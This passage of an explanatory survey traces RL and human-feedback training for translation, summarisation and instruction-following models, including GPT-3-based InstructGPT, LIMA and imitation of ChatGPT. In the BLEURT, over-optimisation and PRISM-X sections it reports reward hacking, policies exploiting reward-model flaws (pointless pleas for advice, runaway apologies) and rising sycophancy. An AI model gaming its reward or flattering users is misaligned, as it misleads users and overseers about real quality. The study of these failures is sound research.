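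α Σ Q(y) (r(y) − r̄) ∇log P(y | x)

Training therefore compares each candidate with the others for the same source sentence, much as GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues report significant improvements over likelihood training in Chinese–English, English–French and English–German translation.

### Google's 2016 translation system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) applied sequence-level training to a much larger system and asked people to judge the results. They first trained their English–French model by likelihood for about six days on 96 graphics processors, then with RL for about three more days, keeping a small likelihood term for stability. Their reward, GLEU, is the lower of two fractions: the fraction of the output's word sequences that appear in the reference, and the fraction of the reference's word sequences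 that appear in the output. Padding the output lowers the first fraction, so GLEU discourages the padding that ROUGE-2 allows.

After RL, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English–French, averaged over eight models, and fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on English–German. Because beam search on a likelihood-trained model tends to produce short translations, the team had also added a length correction and a penalty for leaving source words untranslated. On development data, RL added 1.7 BLEU without these corrections and 0.8 with the best settings for each model, so these simpler decoding changes could supply about half of RL's gain on French.

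Raters fluent in both languages then scored English–French translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Each neural system in this test combined eight models.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, likelihood training then RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Wu, Schuster and colleagues offer three explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. The table allows a rough check on the second. Replacing the phrase-based system with the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 and the rating by 0.59. If BLEU points gained through RL had the same effect on the rating, it should have risen by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. Sampling error could hide a difference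 of that size, so the experiment does not prove that RL failed to improve the translations. But it also gave Google no reason to add RL, and the team left RL out of its tests on production data.

### The constant-reward dispute

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic doubt about whether the reward caused even the gains in BLEU. They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE and a BLEU-based reward, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

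A constant reward should change nothing in expectation, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason.

Individual training steps can change the model even when the average change is zero. Suppose the model gives the next word A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, and every sample earns 1. Drawing A changes A's logit by +0.2 and B's by −0.2, in units of the step size. Drawing B changes A's logit by −0.8 and B's by +0.8. The average change in A's logit is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, but about four steps out of five make A, already the more probable word, more probable still. During training, a translation model rarely samples from the same context more than a handful of times, so in many contexts it never takes the larger step toward B that would offset the steps toward A.

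Choshen and colleagues use the term "peakiness effect" for the resulting concentration of probability on the most likely words. One measure is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out and zero when one word has all the probability. In their translation model, RL with the BLEU-based reward lowered the average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, and it could improve a score even if the model learned nothing about which translations are good.

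Simulations by Choshen and colleagues also suggested that RL could correct an error only if the right token already ranked near the top. They took realistic starting probabilities over 30,715 tokens and gave the highest reward to one target token. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Minimum risk training showed similar limits, and they proved that it doesn't maximise expected reward. In their counterexample, the best value of the model's single parameter is 0.25, but the method settles near 0.295.

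Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, retested the constant reward and did not find the gain. It lowered scores with the settings of their other runs, and added about 0.09 BLEU on average when the learning rate was ten times lower. They also tried a harder task, adapting a model trained on data from a translation competition to TED talks. The table gives BLEU with a beam size of five.

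| Further training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| RL, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| RL, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| RL, BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on references | – | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model's distributions peakier than any other method in the comparison did, but it did not improve BLEU. This is strong evidence that an informative reward can raise BLEU and that the gain doesn't come from peakiness alone.

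The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the familiar domain, Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gains were also small, at most about half a point with this beam. Choshen and colleagues had run RL on data from the collection the model had already learned from, so a reward could add little, and an artefact of training could plausibly produce an equally small gain. The results still differ on the effect of subtracting a baseline from the reward. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a constant stopped learning, and took this as a sign that the reward had not caused the gains. For Kiegeland and Kreutzer, subtracting a running average nearly doubled the gain in the new domain, because it let training push the model away from poor translations.

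However, the last row of the table shows that plain likelihood fine-tuning on the TED references beat every method that used those references only to compute a reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore see the potential of RL in cases where a reward is available but references are not.

Their results are also relevant to exposure bias. Widening the beam from 5 to 50 in the familiar domain lowered BLEU by 0.24 for the original model but by only 0.05 for the model with minimum risk training. They link this to earlier work by Wang and Sennrich, who attributed part of the harm from wide beams to exposure bias and found that minimum risk training reduced it.

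### Better scores than BLEU

Both sides of this dispute used BLEU as the reward and as the test, so neither could show whether readers would notice a difference. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) replaced BLEU with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Their method generates ten candidate translations by beam search and widens the gap between the model's scores for the candidates BLEURT rates highest and lowest.

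BLEURT scores rose for all four language pairs, while BLEU fell for three. For Japanese–English, BLEU dropped from 28.81 to 20.75, which would normally be considered a severe loss. Human raters found only a small difference in adequacy (faithfulness to the source's meaning) for that pair, preferring the new model's translations in 26% of cases and the original's in 29%. Across three language pairs, raters preferred the new model for coverage (how much of the content it kept) in 23% of cases and the original in 17%. For fluency, they preferred each model in 21% of cases.

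These results are clearer evidence against BLEU than for BLEURT. When raters compared each trained model with the original on adequacy, they preferred the model trained on a version of BLEU by 26% to 16%, and the BLEURT-trained model by only 24% to 22%. Yet when they compared the two trained models directly, they slightly preferred the one trained on BLEURT. Such inconsistencies are unsurprising with only 50 comparisons per language pair.

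Learned scores also have loopholes. Shu and colleagues found that BLEURT could give very different scores to two translations that differed only in a rare surname. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training to look for such defects and found outputs that BLEURT rates highly regardless of the text being translated. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such defects to raise its score, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) still addresses how to prevent it in multilingual translation.

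Ten years after its first attempt, Google again trained translation models with RL. The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, applied supervised fine-tuning and then RL to Gemma 3, an open general-purpose model. They combined five rewards so that exploiting one would not be enough to score well. The rewards were a learned quality score, a model that marks individual errors, overlap with a reference translation, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. Two of these mark particular passages, so training could assign credit to single tokens as well as whole translations.

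Professional translators marked errors in the largest model's output for ten language pairs. The model beat Gemma 3 on seven, with the weighted error count for English–Marathi falling from 4.7 to 3.1. The two models were about equal on the two pairs with German as the target. Japanese–English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the new model mistranslated more names. The human ratings were better than in 2016, but they reflect both training stages together, so they don't show how much RL added. The learned score was also used to choose the fine-tuning data. For each source text, the team sampled 128 translations from a larger model and used the score to select the best.

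A sequence-level objective is only as useful as the score it optimizes, and every score in these translation experiments was a substitute for a competent reader's judgment. Some tasks allow a more direct check. *COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026) used minimum risk training on a system that converts pictures of molecules into text notation. One wrong character can turn a correct molecule into an impossible one, and chemistry software can test whether the output is valid and whether it matches the right molecule. The reward gives 0.1 for validity, up to 0.5 for similarity to the right molecule and 0.4 for an exact match.

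On JPO, a benchmark of real-world diagrams, likelihood training alone gave 71.0% exact matches. Alternating it with minimum risk training on 83,000 further examples raised this to 89.1%, while likelihood training with those further molecules reached only 72.6%. Lyu and Ke attribute the gain to the objective rather than the data, but the two runs used different images of the added molecules. Their likelihood training needs the position of every atom, which the real images lacked, so the control used clean computer drawings. Some of the 16.5-point difference may therefore come from training on real images. Even so, being able to train on such images is a practical advantage of a reward, which needs only the correct final answer and no annotation of the steps towards it.

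The model still needed a competent starting point before RL, and Lyu and Ke trained by likelihood alone for the first five passes through the data. A chemical reward also does not guarantee improvement. Lyu and Ke report that RL with GRPO lowered the accuracy of MolSight, a rival system, from 91.2% to 90.3% on one benchmark. MolSight's reward combined molecular similarity with a coarse, hand-made score for three-dimensional structure.

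## Reddit summaries trained on human preferences

Readers' preferences can provide the reward if a model first learns to predict them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Their dataset had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and more than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships.

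### Three ways likelihood departs from quality

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why likelihood training can produce poor summaries. One is that the loss treats serious and minor errors the same, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than a different choice of synonym. In one post, an employee had forgotten to hand in a schedule and so got no shifts that week. A supervised model wrote, incorrectly, that the employee had been "scheduled for the wrong week", and a human rater gave this summary 3 out of 7. A model trained on feedback wrote "I was not scheduled this week", which is correct and differs by only a few tokens, and its summary got 5.

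Another reason to use reinforcement learning is that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate every demonstration, including the bad ones. In a standard dataset of news articles, the reference summaries are the highlights printed on news sites. Raters gave these references an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Part of that gap was due to length. But in 20 of 143 cases, raters preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. The researchers found that 13 of those 20 references left out a key point, probably because the sites wrote them for people who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article, so a model that imitated them perfectly would learn to make things up.

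The remaining reason is exposure bias. Stiennon and colleagues did not measure its effect separately, and errors have little room to accumulate in summaries of at most 48 tokens.

### From comparisons to a reward

The researchers hired people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. Before reading the post, the labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the story would miss. In a test, the labelers agreed with the researchers' choices 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

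The reward model starts as a copy of a supervised summariser, with an added layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. If a labeler preferred summary y₁ to summary y₀, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer y₁. If the preferred summary scores 1 point higher, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss falls to 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The loss depends only on score differences, so the researchers shifted all scores to give the human references an average of zero.

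The reward model is also trained by maximising likelihood, in this case the probability of the labelers' choices. But it learns to predict which of two summaries a careful reader will choose, whereas SFT trains a model to predict the words a Reddit user typed. How much an invented fact lowers a summary's reward therefore depends on how much it affects readers' choices.

The last step trains the summariser with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how much each update changes the policy. A separate network predicts the final reward from the text so far and serves as the baseline. The reward model scores only complete summaries, and the full reward is

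R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

The second term, averaged over the model's own summaries, is the KL penalty. With β = 0.05, as in the main runs, a summary that is 1,000 times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses 0.35 points. When two summaries' scores differ by that much, the reward model predicts that 59% of readers will prefer the higher-scoring one. The penalty preserves variety and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

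### Results against the human references

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. All models used greedy decoding, which had worked best for the supervised models in earlier tests, so a poor sampling rule does not explain the gap.

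A model that sampled from exactly the same distribution as the reference summaries would be preferred to them half the time. Greedy decoding might do a little better by avoiding individual writers' mistakes. The large supervised model, at 43%, was fairly close to the best it could do by imitating these particular writers, so a larger model would have little left to gain.

Length accounts for some of the improvement. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted which summary people preferred from the two models that wrote them and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. The correction removed about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training for the 6.7-billion-parameter models, but the feedback-trained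 model still beat the reference summaries about 65% of the time.

The gains also carried over to news articles. Without any training on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for its supervised counterpart. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.40, and its summaries were about 70% longer.

The reward model can also improve summaries without RL. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model writes N summaries and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward, labelers judged them to be similar in quality. The improvement therefore came mainly from the reward model, and PPO achieved it without generating many summaries for every post. Swamy and colleagues later used the same task to test whether sampling during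 training helps when the preference data stay the same.

### Log-probability as a judge of quality

The reward model can rank summaries by score, and the SFT model can rank them by log-probability. Stiennon and colleagues compared both rankings with human choices, which directly tests whether likelihood tracks quality. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a ranking could not match human choices merely by favouring the better model's summaries. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each ranking matched a labeler's choice; guessing would give 50%.

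| Source of the summaries | Another labeler | Reward model, 6.7B | Log-probability, 1.3B | Log-probability, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3B | 68.6 | 70.8 | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 70.8 | 69.7 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Feedback-trained, 6.7B | 60.4 | 62.3 | 48.0 | 47.3 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 66.9 | 66.5 | 45.7 | 47.6 |

The reward model agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other. Log-probability agreed with them much less often, and on the feedback-trained model's summaries it was no better than guessing. Log-probability from a supervised model five times as large agreed with labelers more often in two of the table's four rows and slightly less often in the other two.

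Length explains part of the failure. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so log-probability favored the shorter Reddit summary in 70% to 74% of pairs, while labelers slightly preferred longer ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested four open chat models that had already been through preference training. The models gave the answer people preferred a higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised this to 53% or 54%, still close to chance.

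RL probably caused another part of the drop on the feedback-trained model's summaries. The trade-off that Tan and colleagues described applies here. If the ideal policy writes two summaries equally often, the one with the higher reward must have had a lower probability under the SFT model. Consistent with this, the 6.7B reward model and the 6.7B log-probability agreed on 61.5% of pairs from the small supervised model and 54.5% from the large one, but on only 44.7% of pairs from the feedback-trained model.

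The supervised models' Reddit summaries are therefore a fairer test of likelihood, which matched human preferences on them 54% to 62% of the time. This is better than guessing and about as good as ROUGE, which matched them 57% or 58% of the time. Likelihood is better at detecting plain errors. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* found that a simple probability threshold was around 75% accurate at judging whether answers were correct, about the same as a language model judge with 3 or 7 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter judge reached 82%.

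Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on only the answers that people had preferred, and the models hardly improved at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones. The researchers suggest that this is because such training contains no information about how the two answers compare, so a model may learn to write like the better answers without learning what made them better.

### What the reward model learned

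Stiennon and colleagues altered summaries in controlled ways to see what the reward model responds to. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 93% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 97% of the time. Such a swap ruins the summary even though it changes few tokens.

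The reward model was worse at judging brevity. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, the smaller reward model preferred the reference summary with a pointless "What should I do?" added at the end to the same summary without it about two times out of three.

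### Over-optimisation

A policy optimized hard enough against a reward model will exploit its weaknesses. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less, while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with human choices. The most extreme policy in this experiment had moved about 250 nats from the SFT model in KL divergence, compared with 14 to 18 for their final models. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help. Nearly all its printed samples end with a similar plea, which may come from the reward model's bias toward requests for advice.

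Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The problem is worse with ROUGE. In best-of-N tests, human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level when ROUGE chose the summaries than when a reward model did.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect precisely by replacing the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the gold model then scored the resulting policies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

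best-of-N: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

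Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy and acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model does not explain the decline. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Among answers that score 2 points above average, the true quality is on average 1 point above. Only half the gain in score is real, but average true quality still rises with the score. For it to fall, the errors have to be larger or more misleading in the kind of text that optimization favors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*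 (2026) makes the same point and cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which an imperfect reward can also lead to steady improvement or immediate decline. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy matters most among the very best answers, which are also the least represented in a reward model's training data.

One remedy for over-optimisation is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest output. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with small models and a simulated judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when each new reward model was trained on the comparisons from every round so far. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that over-optimised early often failed to recover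 unless training restarted from the SFT model.

Adding more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Across the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M rises by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments well, although a version using log M without the square root fitted nearly as well. They used a simulated judge, and they selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training a policy.

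They advise letting K grow in line with log M. For 64,832 comparisons, log M is about 11. The final Reddit models were somewhat higher, at 14 to 18 nats, and people still liked them. The rule is probably not an exact limit for RL, since Gao and colleagues found that RL moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

Current systems still have this problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix it.

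Even a perfect predictor of human choices would have some of these faults, because people reward them. In the *PRISM-X* experiment (2026), real users consistently preferred models fine-tuned on preferences. Those models wrote longer answers, and length predicted which answers people liked. They also scored half a point higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The reward model's bias toward long summaries was an error, because people liked the shortened versions more than it predicted. More accurate predictions of what users like would not remove sycophancy, so it is harder to correct.

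### The missing baseline

The Reddit experiment compares two kinds of data as well as two kinds of training. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. The feedback models learned from these and from thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised judgement. For a fair comparison, people would have had to spend the same number of hours writing excellent summaries for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it would have cost too much. The Reddit users' summaries left room for improvement, since raters gave full marks to only 23% of them, compared with 45% of the summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

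*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) filled part of this gap by varying how a fixed number of training examples was divided between demonstrations and comparisons, on the same Reddit data and three other tasks. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger totals, it was better for most of the examples to be comparisons. On summarisation, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. Counting examples equally is reasonable here because, in the published estimates the paper cites, a human demonstration costs between one and two times as much as a comparison.

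This supports the view that comparisons teach something that more demonstrations of the same quality do not. But Raghavendra and colleagues trained with DPO, so their result is about preference data, not RL. They also used a language model to judge the summaries. Their demonstrations were the same casual Reddit summaries, whereas OpenAI paid people to write better demonstrations for its next system, InstructGPT.

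## InstructGPT and the case for better demonstrations instead

InstructGPT extended the use of human feedback in training from summarization to almost any written request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The contractors also wrote some of the prompts, and others came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT.

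| Stage | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The PPO stage used a KL penalty, as in the Reddit experiment. It also included a likelihood term on pretraining text, because RL without it lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

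### Two baselines for InstructGPT

The best-known result is that people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with text that steered it towards following instructions. But this GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned, so these figures combine the effects of SFT and RL.

Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model shows what RL added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 points. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, so the result does not depend on using judges whose own preferences trained the reward model.

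The SFT model had some disadvantages, however. All the test prompts came from customers, but only 1,430 of the SFT model's training prompts did. The contractors' demonstrations were also short, averaging 88 tokens for customers' prompts and 38 for prompts the contractors had written themselves, where the median was 18. On a separate toxicity test, the SFT model's continuations fitted the prompt worst and labelers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues think this may be because the continuations were very short or degenerate. Longer demonstrations on more customer prompts might therefore have closed some of the gap without RL.

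Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of demonstrations matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%, although the SFT model had learned from only about 13,000 examples. The public collections are weighted toward tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

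### Validation loss and human ratings

Developers usually decide when to stop SFT by watching the validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. For InstructGPT's SFT models, this loss began to rise after one epoch, or one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 epochs because the extra training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. They chose the final SFT models by reward score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Because the reward model was trained on human comparisons, the SFT baseline benefited from those comparisons even without RL. The RL run started from a different SFT model, trained for only two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in.

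The loss can rise while answers improve because it heavily penalizes giving a reference token very low probability. Suppose further training lowers the probability of one reference token from 0.1 to 0.001. This adds 4.6 nats to the loss, enough to cancel the gain from 25 other tokens whose probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Users might well prefer the new model, since it produces those 25 tokens more reliably and the old model rarely produced the other one anyway.

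This is evidence against held-out likelihood as a measure of quality, but not against likelihood training, which produced the improvement. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which pretrained models were trained on a very small set of texts until they badly overfitted it. Human raters preferred their open-ended writing to that of the original models. Even with greedy decoding, the overfitted models repeated themselves less than the originals did with nucleus sampling, and they rarely copied long passages from the training texts. SFT can therefore remove some of the repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found, even when it raises the model's loss on new text.

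### LIMA's thousand examples

If 13,000 suitable demonstrations can beat a million unsuitable ones, a few excellent demonstrations might make RL unnecessary. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment") by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and selected 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

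Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems, and judged LIMA's equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. The DaVinci003 result is striking because that model had been trained with RL from human feedback. But DaVinci003 also came from a different pretrained model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL. A direct test would have compared LIMA with a version of LIMA further trained with RL.

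Zhou and colleagues explain their result with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. Their other experiments fit this view. With a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples gave no improvement, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

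LIMA's quality also rose as its perplexity on held-out text got worse, so its developers chose the final model by reading its answers to 50 prompts. This supports the InstructGPT finding with a different pretrained model and different data.

LIMA had some weaknesses that the average preference rates don't show. Zhou and colleagues report that it was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a poor answer. The test prompts were also fairly close to the training data, since 43 of the 50 that the researchers examined had a training example in a related format. However, a small sample of unfamiliar prompts gave similar results.

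### Imitating ChatGPT

Instead of writing demonstrations, developers can collect them from a stronger model. In 2023 several groups did this with ChatGPT and reported that small open models had almost caught up with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data, mostly conversations users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

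Tests of knowledge gave a different result. The table shows the accuracy of two sizes of LLaMA on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, the figure rose to 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But when asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave a well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

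These results are consistent with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues agree that abilities come mainly from pretraining, and found that a larger pretrained model helped more than additional imitation data. They disagree with the further conclusion that a model is as good as the one it imitates if its style is good and earns high ratings. The third row of the table also shows that targeted demonstrations can improve performance on a particular task, so they are not objecting to SFT in general.

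These experiments also don't show that RL would have done better. Gudibande and colleagues did not try RL with ChatGPT as the judge, but they list it as a possible way to improve the results. If crowdworkers miss confidently stated errors, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to miss them too. The same concern applies to InstructGPT's 73.4%, although its labelers had more training and closer supervision than ordinary crowdworkers.

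More recent work has made the boundary between style and ability less clear. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that the token changes it classed as superficial were mostly stylistic and concentrated near the start of answers. Yet opening an answer with a phrase such as "To find" led a model to work step by step and reach correct answers more consistently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis defines "knowledge" and "capabilities" too vaguely for critics and supporters to settle their disagreement.

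On tasks with checkable answers, a few examples appear to be enough to teach a model the form of an answer but not the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier evidence that style stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. In its own experiments with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, minimal SFT taught the required structure, and RL then improved the reasoning.

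### When imitation beats its demonstrators

Demonstrations become less useful once a model writes as well as the people who supply them. Meta reached this point with the chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its developers replaced millions of public examples with 27,540 carefully checked ones, which improved the results. When they then compared 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's, the model's were often competitive. So they shifted their effort from writing answers to comparing them, and collected more than a million comparisons.

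A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its demonstrators, but *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that it cannot in one idealised case. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, each equally often, and a model learns their combined distribution perfectly. If the model samples at temperature 1, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

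At a low temperature, the model instead chooses the answer with the most support, which works like a majority vote. Suppose three experts answer questions with ten options each. Each expert knows a different third of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so each is right 40% of the time. On any question, their combined distribution gives the correct option 40% and each wrong option about 6.7%. Ordinary sampling is therefore right 40% of the time, while choosing the most probable option is always right.

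The same method can beat even a single expert whose mistakes are random. In general, low-temperature sampling beats the best expert exactly when the most probable answers earn a higher average reward than that expert. The experts' errors therefore need to be scattered, or the experts need to be strong in different areas that the test covers. If most of them make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it more often.

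Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models on records of human chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a level of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not play better than the players in its data, which the researchers attribute to stronger players varying less in the moves they chose. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, probably because it avoided serious blunders there.

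Imitation can therefore exceed every demonstrator without RL. It is less certain how far this extends to chatbots. A chess move is a single choice among a few dozen options, whereas a low temperature in writing favors the most likely token at each step, which may never produce the best complete answer. Zhang and colleagues still found that lower temperatures improved language models' short answers to reading-comprehension questions. They attribute their chess result to removing errors and say it is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and adds two others, skill selection and skill generalization, which also depend on diverse data.

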